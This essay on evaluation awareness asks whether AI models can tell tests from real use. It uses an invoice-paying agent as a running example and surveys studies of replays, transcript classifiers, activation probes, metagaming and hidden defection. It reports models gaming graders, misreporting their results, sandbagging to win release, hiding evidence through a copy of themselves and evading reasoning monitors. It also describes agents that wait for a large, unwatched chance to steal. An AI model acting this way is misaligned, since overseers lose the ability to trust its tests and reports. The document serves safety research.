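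One remedy is to base tests on real work. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.8 and described the results in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release. In Anthropic's usual audits, another AI model, the investigator, invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the output of any tools the tested model calls. For some tests, Anthropic gave the investigator a summary of a real session from inside the company, but the investigator still had to invent all the messages and tool results. For others, Anthropic gave it the full transcript of a real session to continue and a sandbox, an isolated computer where commands actually run.

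Anthropic then asked Opus 4.8 how likely each session was to be synthetic, and compared the answers with those the model gave for 89 real sessions. The model had more trouble with sessions that used real transcripts and the sandbox, but it readily picked out the fully simulated ones. This concerned Anthropic, because it had put more work into making those simulations realistic than went into most other alignment tests it knew of. It suspects that AI-written text contains subtle clues in its style and storytelling that are hard to remove even with careful instructions.

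Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in the better result for the sandbox sessions. These sessions were almost entirely text from the original, with a few invented turns at the end, so the model may have been judging mostly genuine material. In a test for misconduct, those invented turns are likely to contain the temptation, and a suspicious model would examine them most closely. A malicious model could also have pretended not to notice the invented text. In separate testing, the UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could tell real records from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

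Anthropic has continued in this direction. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that the company's 2026 risk report describes scenarios seeded from real internal transcripts and backed by realistic infrastructure. For the invoice agent, a test might open with last Tuesday's actual mailbox and use a working copy of the payment system.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, may be more common than the company believes. According to Kumari, Anthropic therefore intends to maintain other arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models while they do real work.

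The risk report also distinguishes misalignment that appears across many situations from misalignment that depends on a narrow context. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the narrow context might be one where the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or one where it has a lot to gain. Either would make narrow misalignment more dangerous than it sounds. The agent that steals on 5% of payments is an example, since its misconduct depends on a context that its tests almost never contain.

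### Replaying real conversations

If a few invented turns can give a test away, a tester might use real conversations instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this for ordinary chat. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off just after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders check the replies for misconduct and estimate how common each kind will be after release. After release, OpenAI checks these estimates by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

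OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. Because it judged about 95% of both kinds to be real, that verdict was almost useless for distinguishing them, and k, in the terms used above, was almost exactly 1.

This is a very good result, but it does not rule out the problem with the 5% of payments. A yes-or-no label does not record how confident the model was, so the two percentages might look the same even if the model was confident about a small share of real conversations and was guessing about the rest.

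Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misconduct whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods, simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, while tests made from deliberately difficult prompts did so 7 times. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what users asked for. Such differences can therefore distort a test even if the model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

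Replays could also make a high test share practical. Suppose the company replays each large payment nine times on an isolated copy of the agent. Up to the moment of decision, every replay contains exactly what the agent saw on the real occasion, so the agent can't use that material to tell them apart. The test share would be 90%, enough to deter the $405,000 theft in the earlier example, and none of the replays would reach the accounts department. This fails if the agent can look up today's date or the current state of a bank account, because the replays would be out of date.

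### When the tools are fake

An agent may make hundreds of requests to other software in one task, and each answer affects what it does next. A tester can't safely connect the new model to live systems, because the model might then cause the harm the tester is looking for.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past requests and responses, and read-only versions of some network services. If the new agent repeated a request from the original session, it could receive the original answer. If it made a new request that needed only the code, the second model could run the command and return the true result.

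To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. The model wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the additions, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing at random would give 50%.

The judge only read finished sessions, while an agent inside the simulation can test how it responds. If the agent saves a file and later finds an older version in its place, realistic wording can't hide the inconsistency. OpenAI says a weakness of its method is that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that the environment is artificial, even when the task came from real use, and so change how the model behaves. It expects the problem to grow as models get better at spotting inconsistencies.

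The bank would be the hardest part to simulate for the invoice agent. The company can easily test for a one-step theft, such as paying the wrong account, because it can stop the replay at that step. Testing for a theft that involves opening an account, waiting for confirmation and moving the money in stages requires a simulated bank that stays consistent for days.

A replay also contains only the kinds of opportunities the older model met. OpenAI says it cannot expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If the company has never let an agent pay more than $5,000, a replay of last year's invoices will not show what the agent would do with the main account.

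### Making real occasions look like tests

The company can also reduce k by removing from real payments whatever details the tests lack, instead of adding realistic details to the tests. It might copy every invoice into a standard form, hide the earlier correspondence with the supplier and release payments only after a delay. The agent would then see the same plain form and the same "accepted" message whether the payment was real or a test.

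The company does not have to invent anything to do this, so it is most useful for cues that nobody can fake, such as a supplier's ten-year history of emails. But the company would have to remove the cue from a large share of the payments that carry it. In the example with a test share of 50%, it would have to cut the share of real payments with the cue from 5% to 0.9% to get k down to 9. Adding the cue to five more tests in every thousand would have the same effect.

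The details that show a payment is real often also help the agent do its job. An agent that can't read a supplier's old emails may not notice that a new invoice comes from an impostor. Hiding those emails to protect the company against a dishonest agent would therefore make an honest agent easier to fool. Delays and standard forms also slow the agent's work, and they may remove the unusual details that should make it ask for help.

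An agent that thinks any occasion could be a test may also take real ones less seriously. People who have sat through many fire drills are sometimes slow to leave when there is a fire. Similarly, an agent that receives an urgent and genuine warning about fraud might spend its effort working out what an examiner would like to see, or decide that the outcome doesn't matter. If the agent behaves well because it cares about real consequences, persuading it that nothing is real would weaken the motive that the company wants to keep.

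A moderate version avoids most of these drawbacks. The company could let the agent keep its information but pass every payment, real or staged, through the same software, with the same one-hour hold and the same messages. This would remove the accidental differences, which are likely to be the most common.

### Occasions that nobody can stage

No tester can imitate some opportunities. Suppose the company agrees to buy a competitor for $50 million, and the agent is to send the money. Newspapers have reported the deal, and both companies have filed public documents about it. The company can still send the agent test invoices in the weeks around the purchase, but it cannot fake the purchase itself. If the agent can read the news, it will know that this transfer is real. Such public evidence never appears in a test, so k is infinite, and no test share below 100% would deter a theft.

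Cutting the agent off from the news would make the event easier to fake, but the agent would know less about the company's affairs. Even then, the agent could recognise the test from a single mistake in any of the tester's documents.

The most important occasion of this kind is one in which the system has gained power over the people who used to test it. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom between two daughters who flattered him while he was deciding, and they show their contempt for him once they hold power and he does not. Karnofsky applies this to AI systems that may later have a real chance to take control, like the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

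It is hard to test how an AI system would use power without revealing the test or giving it real power, because the system can check whether its power is real by using it. Lear would have had the same difficulty if he had tested his daughters by pretending to abdicate. They would soon have given orders to his soldiers. If the soldiers had refused, the daughters would have discovered the pretence, and if the soldiers had obeyed, the daughters would have had real power.

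The problem can arise without deceit. A system might cooperate sincerely while people are in charge and change when its situation does, as some people do after a promotion. Its earlier good conduct would have been genuine but still a poor guide to its later conduct. Raising trust gradually works reasonably well when each step is small and someone can reverse it, but it does not help with a step after which nobody can reverse anything.

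Karnofsky contrasts this with Volkswagen, which he guesses regulators caught because they could test the cars on real roads and understand the software used to cheat. Both may be impossible with a powerful AI system. Nobody should give it a real opportunity to disempower people just to see what happens, and researchers may not be able to read its intentions from its internal workings. Better methods for examining models could make those intentions easier to read, but staging tests more realistically will not make a real opportunity safe to offer.

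For the $50 million transfer, it would be simpler for the company to have two people send the money themselves. The company can also lower the agent's daily limit before the deal becomes public, when the agent can't yet know that an opportunity that is clearly not a test is coming.

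## Measuring whether AI models can tell tests from real use

The company can search its own invoices for cues, but the agent may detect differences that no person would. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how well models recognise tests, and developers now often report the results when they release a model.

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it considers this unprompted, and whether it then behaves differently. One invoice agent might identify nine in ten invented suppliers when asked but never think to look for them while paying bills. Another might wrongly suspect that half its real invoices are tests and still pay them all correctly. The company loses money only if the agent's behaviour changes, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

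### Asking models to sort transcripts

Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model transcripts of AI sessions and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this kind in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of the nine models they tested reached an AUROC of 0.83.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, revised the method and applied it to 12 models. Of their 746 transcripts, 413 came from tests, including ones that developers report in system cards, and 333 came from real chats and coding sessions. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it. Most of the questions ask outright whether the session was an evaluation, but a few are indirect, such as whether the exchange seems to have arisen naturally. The model's score for the transcript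 is

P(eval) = answers that point to a test / questions asked.

The researchers calculate AUROC from these scores. Measuring only the share of tests that a model recognises would not be enough, because a model that called everything a test would recognise them all.

The lowest AUROC was 0.76, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the highest was 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each family of closed-source models, which outsiders cannot download, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but Opus is also a much larger model than Haiku, which may explain part of the increase. Opus 4.6 would still rate a random real session as more test-like than a random test about one time in nine.

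The result depends partly on which questions the researchers ask. For each model, Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to try all 21,699 possible sets of one to five questions from a list of 20. A search that large can turn up a set that did well by luck, so they checked the method on held-back transcripts from four models. The chosen questions beat the fixed set from the 2025 study for three of the models and did about as well for the fourth. The fixed set had understated some models' AUROC by as much as 0.08, so a low score may only mean that the researchers asked that model the wrong questions.

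Scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models each produce sessions based on real use, then had all six judge them. Every judge found the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. The average P(eval) was 0.41 for Claude's sessions, 0.53 for those by GPT models and 0.60 for those by Gemini models. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, when it should have accounted for none. This can change a ranking of models, because if the real sessions in a comparison all come from Claude, they look unusually real, and any model judging them will seem better at spotting tests.

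This effect remained even when the judge rewrote the last nine messages of a session. That could be a problem for the replays described earlier, in which an older model wrote most of the text. But models rated sessions from their own family almost as test-like as sessions from other families (0.50 against 0.52), so there is little sign that they treat unfamiliar writing as evidence of a test.

The mix of transcripts may make the task easier too. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and in the rest an agent uses tools. A model that knew only that chats are more likely to be tests would score

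0.5 + (0.76 − 0.56) / 2 = 0.60.

Classifying transcripts also differs greatly from doing a task such as paying invoices. The model reads a finished session with nothing at stake, and the question tells it what to look for. The method relies on honest answers too. With five questions, P(eval) can take only six values, too few to identify the small number of sessions that a model would classify as real with certainty.

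### Reading what a model writes before it acts

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers can search this reasoning for remarks about tests to see whether a model raises the subject unprompted.

Such remarks have become common. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.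 OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

A model does nothing wrong by saying that it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance to its models, which allows them to point out a suspected test but asks them to behave as if the consequences may be real. Such remarks can still make a test useless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

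This method misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing anything about it. Li and colleagues point out that models that do not reason at length before answering mention tests less than 1% of the time. There is no sign that this is because they are unaware of the tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review from June 2026, describes an earlier Claude Mythos model that acted on its awareness of a test and left no trace of this in its reasoning.

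Models may also be able to hide such thoughts deliberately. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes research by OpenAI and several universities that gave 13 models problems to solve along with instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. These low rates were reassuring in March 2026, but the research covered models as old as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none newer than GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its chain of thought better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. A company that found no mention of tests in its agent's reasoning would therefore have learned less from this in December than in March.

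### Looking for recognition inside the model

If a model's words are incomplete, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Heidari and colleagues did this with six open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Subtracting the activations for one from those for the other, and averaging over the pairs, gave a direction:

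v = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator").

To score a new prompt with activations a, they measured how far a points along this direction:

score = a · v / |v|.

A high score along this direction suggests that the prompt resembles real use. The researchers then tested the direction on real conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark. In every model, it separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer.

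The models' answers seldom showed signs of test awareness. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to the honesty questions from each model and had GPT-5.4 check them for such signs. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal score also didn't predict which questions would produce these signs. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than with a randomly chosen direction.

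This is some evidence that models have more information about whether they are being tested than their answers reveal, but an AUROC of 0.7 is modest, and it comes from the best layer of each model. Real conversations also differ from benchmark questions in subject and style, so the direction may pick up some of those differences and have little to do with any belief about being tested. However, when the researchers pushed the activations of several models towards the "AI evaluator" side, the models talked more about being tested, which supports a link to such a belief. In the two models whose training stages the researchers could compare, the distinction was already present before training to act as an assistant, so a model can apparently learn much of what it needs to recognise a test just by learning to predict text.

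Anthropic used a related method on Mythos 5.2. For each transcript from its automated audits, an investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice it made. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more on this measure, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

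This measures behaviour more directly than counting remarks does. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the affected choices were better or worse as a result. A transcript in which the model refused to steal because it suspected a test would count towards the 43%, and so would one in which it took the money because it thought the money was imaginary.

### Changing what the model believes

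Researchers can change whether a model believes it is being tested and observe how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes misbehaved more. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* cites similar evidence from an Opus model, which misbehaved less when it mentioned being tested and more when researchers made such mentions rarer.

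*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, covers work with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of its model o3. Removing the model's remarks about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour, and adding such remarks lowered it. Some of the training meant to improve o3's behaviour had at least doubled how often it showed awareness of being tested, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the model recognising more tests.

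However, these interventions are crude. The activations that mark a scenario as a test may also mark it as odd or improper. A model that can no longer notice that something is wrong with a request could misbehave more, even if recognising tests had never made it behave better.

An easier approach is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports trying this on two Claude models. The models worked in a honeypot that offered an obvious way to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour".

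| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths but hardly affected its predecessor's. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one wording in one honeypot, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line may also have done more than reveal the test, since an honest but careless agent might read it as a hint to follow the rules more strictly, as an employee might on seeing a sign about expense claims.

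Other results from peralice are harder to explain as carefulness. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, while the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a flaw, it exploited the flaw. In some of the honeypot runs, it had also misreported the numbers in its own code so convincingly that peralice at first thought the graders had wrongly accused it. Overall, peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does, although a company that judged the two models by honeypots alone would have thought Fable 5.2 much more honest.

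### When models behave worse in the test

A larger study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that all six models it examined respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the earlier evidence, which fits the common worry that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning that it comes across during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae, which reports the detailed figures.

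In their reasoning, the models said they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference. A correct description raised the success rate, and an incorrect one lowered it.

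Models that guessed the test's purpose for themselves showed the same pattern. Those that correctly inferred that it tested whether they respected warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Others thought it tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. It makes sense that this second group did worse. Suppose the invoice agent finds a note telling it not to pay a certain supplier until a manager has confirmed the account. If it thinks an examiner planted the note to see whether strangers can give it orders, it will ignore the note and pay.

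This may also explain why one added line had such an effect on Fable 5.2. The line described the benchmark as a measure of the model's behaviour, which nearly states the test's purpose.

Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones and that they studied only six models. The test cases may simply have been harder than the real ones, because their designers wanted to provoke failures. But OpenAI notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. So a test can show which of two models is more careful, even if its figures for both are wrong.

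The percentages can also be used to estimate roughly how many tests the company would need if its invoice agent recognised tests this well. Suppose the agent suspected tests as often as these models did, and treated every payment it didn't suspect as real. It would have no suspicion on 76.5% to 95.4% of real payments and in 16.3% to 43.0% of tests. The absence of suspicion would therefore be between 1.8 and 5.9 times as common on real payments as in tests (this ratio is k in the notation used earlier). With G at 5,000 and L at 45,000, the company would need between 20 and 65 tests for every 100 real payments, compared with 11 if the agent could not tell the difference. Running that many tests would be expensive but possible. The estimate does not cover rarer and stronger cues, which could make k much larger on a few payments.

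*Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini models sometimes acted unethically even while reasoning that the situation was simulated or fictional. A model might not hold back if it reasons that nobody can get hurt. So a company that caught its agent stealing from an invented supplier could not be sure that the agent would steal from a real one.

Training can also teach a model to behave badly when it sees signs of a grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than ordinary Claude at refusing harmful requests from users. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible, it did some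 of the things it had otherwise refused to do. Signs of a test made this model behave worse because cheating had earned it high grades in training.

### Reasoning about the grader

These results look less contradictory if the model is trying to work out what will score well. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters don't have. An invoice agent would be metagaming if it paid a bill correctly because it expected an auditor to call the supplier.

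Metagaming is broader than recognising a test. A model can do it in real use, by reasoning about whether a monitor will flag its next step. It can also be wrong about what a grader rewards. In OpenAI's example, a model correctly identifies a test of its alignment but concludes that the test rewards following instructions, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one.

OpenAI tracked the habit during part of o3's training, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. Metagaming in general became more common in both alignment and ability tests. The increase also appeared in tasks where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone does not explain it. A more likely explanation is that training rewards whatever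 gets a high score, and thinking about how the score works often helps.

Incentives also mattered. In one scenario, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain level would prevent its release. Signs of awareness increased during training in this scenario, but not when OpenAI reversed the rule so that a low score would prevent release. Both times, the model had the same information about being tested, so the difference probably came from whether it had a reason to fail on purpose. Kumari reports Anthropic's broader concern that a model might hide its abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

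Later training, including training for safety, had mixed effects. In the scenario where a high score would prevent release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another scenario, which tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether metagaming fell because the model had stopped thinking about the grader or because it had only stopped writing about it.

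Training against metagaming might make that uncertainty worse, since a model penalised for mentioning the grader could learn to stop mentioning it. OpenAI also worries about developers turning each case of misconduct they catch into a new test and training on it. This corrects the misconduct that monitors detect, so it could favour models that misbehave only where monitors do not look.

In samples of everyday use, OpenAI found metagaming in only about 0.01% of its own staff's Codex conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. Hsu and Arnesen's lowest figure for suspicion in real use, 4.6%, is hundreds of times higher. They studied different models and selected moments when an agent met a warning, which it might well suspect someone had planted. An average over all traffic would greatly understate how often an agent is suspicious at the moments that matter.

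### Recognising a test and waiting for a real chance

Leading models now often recognise when they are being tested, and this is becoming more common. Li and colleagues' rankings, Anthropic's internal measurements and remarks in models' own reasoning all support both findings. There is also good evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test, although how their behaviour changes depends on the model and on what it predicts the examiner wants.

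None of these studies shows that any model is holding back until a high-stakes occasion arrives. A model doing that would need a lasting goal that conflicts with its principal's, the restraint to pass up small gains, and enough confidence to act when a real chance came. The studies mainly concern the last requirement. Most of the misconduct they found is also the kind that a patient defector would have avoided.

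Four imaginary invoice agents show what a comparison of tests with real use can and cannot reveal:

| Agent | In an occasion it believes is a test | In a small payment it believes is real | In a huge payment it believes is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Pays correctly | Pays correctly | Pays correctly |
| Treats tests as games | May steal | Pays correctly | Pays correctly |
| Steals whenever it feels unwatched | Pays correctly | Steals | Steals |
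| Waits for a large gain | Pays correctly | Pays correctly | Steals |

Hsu and Arnesen's method compares conduct in the first two columns. It could expose the agent that treats tests as games and the one that steals whenever it feels unwatched, because both behave differently in tests than in ordinary work. It could not distinguish the honest agent from the one that waits, no matter how many models and cases the researchers added, because those two differ only in the last column.

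Researchers could get closer by varying the stakes and the model's beliefs separately. They might give the agent payments of $300, $30,000 and $3 million, persuade it in half the cases that the payment is real, and check whether it misbehaves only when the payment is both large and apparently real. Without the large payments, a fall in cheating like Fable 5.2's shows that a model responds to the chance of getting caught, but not that it is waiting to defect. Including large payments would again require researchers to make a staged transfer look real, and the models most able to wait would also be the hardest to convince.

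## Interpreting a clean record and responding to a caught defection

Even if the invoice agent passed all 300 of the company's tests and could not recognise any of them as tests, it might still be stealing fairly often.

### How much a run of clean tests rules out

If an agent steals on a fraction p of occasions, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run has a 5% chance, which is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that new operations had no complications. A surgeon with no complications in 300 operations can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1%.

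The company can conclude the same about its agent. If it makes 1,200 large payments a year, a theft rate of 1% would mean 12 thefts a year, or $60,000 at $5,000 each. The company needs 299 tests to have a 95% chance of catching an agent that steals 1% of the time, and 2,995 tests for an agent that steals 0.1% of the time.

These figures assume that the agent treats every test as real. If it recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those, only one test in five counts, and the company needs about 1,500 tests to find an agent that steals 1% of the time. The bound also covers only occasions like the ones tested, so 3,000 clean tests with $5,000 invoices put no limit on how often the agent would steal $3 million.

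### A floor that more tests cannot lower

An agent that recognises every test of a certain kind will pass any number of them. Suppose the company starts with a 10% belief that its agent is untrustworthy, and thinks there is a 30% chance that an untrustworthy agent would recognise all its tests. An endless run of clean results would rule out the untrustworthy agents that can't recognise the tests, but not the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is untrustworthy can't fall below

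(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3.2%.

If the untrustworthy agents that don't recognise the tests fail 5% of them, the probability falls like this:

| Clean tests | Probability that the agent is untrustworthy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% |

The last 900 tests make almost no difference. Whether 3.2% is acceptable depends on how much is at risk. The expected loss is at most about $1,900 if $60,000 is at risk, and at most about $160,000 if $5 million is.

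Adding a different kind of test can lower the floor. The company might use replays of real invoices as well as invented suppliers. Suppose an untrustworthy agent has a 30% chance of recognising all the replays, whether or not it recognises the invented suppliers. The chance that it recognises both is then 9%, and the floor drops to 1.0%. But an agent that is good at spotting one kind of test is probably good at spotting others. If an agent that recognises all the invented suppliers has an 80% chance of recognising all the replays too, the floor drops only to 2.6%.

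The company could also train a copy of the agent to steal and check whether the tests catch it. If they do, the 30% estimate should come down, though a copy that learned to steal from examples may be clumsier than an agent that worked out how to steal on its own.

Evidence that does not come from behaviour could help most, because an agent can't produce it just by behaving well. Suppose a method for examining an agent's internal activity flags half of the untrustworthy agents that pass every test and 5% of the honest ones. If it did not flag this agent, the floor would fall from 3.2% to 1.7%.

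No such method is reliable yet. The internal directions described earlier separate whole sets of text, which is easier than telling whether a model recognised one particular test. Checking a method on single tests is hard because nobody knows whether the model recognised each one. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) got round this by training an open-weight model to add a section sign to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning evaluation in its written reasoning. The sign seemed to follow the model's belief. On one set of harmful requests, the share of answers with the sign rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the prompt described the session as an evaluation.

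The researchers then tried to predict from the model's activations whether the sign would appear. They used ten probes like those directions, 22 readings from a technique that translates activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. The model was relying on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, but none of these methods consistently beat chance, so they don't change the floor.

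### When visible misconduct disappears

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected more cheating on its software tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such open misconduct, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it "could become more concerned" if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection.

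METR worried about this because, in some of the incidents that OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR had also seen the model reason about the test environment. Outside testers need deep access to the developer's systems to find out whether further training has made a model more honest or only better at avoiding the monitors, and an ordinary evaluation doesn't give them that access. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

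Despite the remark, a test result can still be good news. Suppose the company thinks there is a 45% chance that a new agent is honest, a 50% chance that it breaks rules openly, and a 5% chance that it is waiting for a large gain. Open rule-breakers always fail the tests, and the other two kinds always pass. If the agent passes, the chance that it is honest rises to 90% and the chance that it is waiting rises to 10%. The company is much better off overall, but its tests can't detect the remaining danger.

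METR worries that misconduct may disappear because agents learn to hide it. Suppose the company retrains an agent of unknown type until it passes every test, and this turns four fifths of open rule-breakers into honest agents and one fifth into agents that hide their misconduct. The agent is now better on average, but the chance that it is a hidden defector, which the company can't identify, has risen from 5% to 15%.

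nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a useful question to ask of any safety report: would a deceptive model have produced the same results? OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had some results that pass this check better than others. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its testers took the hardest problems in a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a tempting target in systems that the model had no business attacking. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on tests of this kind, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks, and it cautions that a rate of zero here is limited evidence about other situations.

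A deceptive model could easily have produced that zero. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in at least half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. The post also argues that Astra improved most on tests resembling a known incident and much less in realistic work, as one would expect if OpenAI had been fixing failures one at a time. Results from realistic office tasks partly support this. With OpenAI's instructions about when to ask for approval, the rate of harmful outcomes was 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Without those instructions, it was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra, a larger improvement than the post suggests.

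Astra also received about 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol when OpenAI simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. This is better evidence than the zero result, because models are less able to distinguish such simulations from real use. But the graders relied on Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating.

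By December 2026, some of what METR had described was happening. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios and found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in scoring 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra was more aware of tests than its predecessor but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Scores would also stay level if the model had not changed, so thezvi goes too far in arguing that similar scores combined with greater test awareness mean OpenAI is losing ground. A company choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash should still prefer Astra, because open cheating does real damage and a model that cheats openly may have hidden faults as well.

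### What to do after a catch

Now suppose a test catches the agent sending $5,000 to the decoy account. The company should lower the limit for every copy immediately, before working out what happened, since the others probably share the fault. If the cause turns out to be innocent, it can restore the limit in an afternoon. It should also keep the records and the exact version of the agent so that it can investigate.

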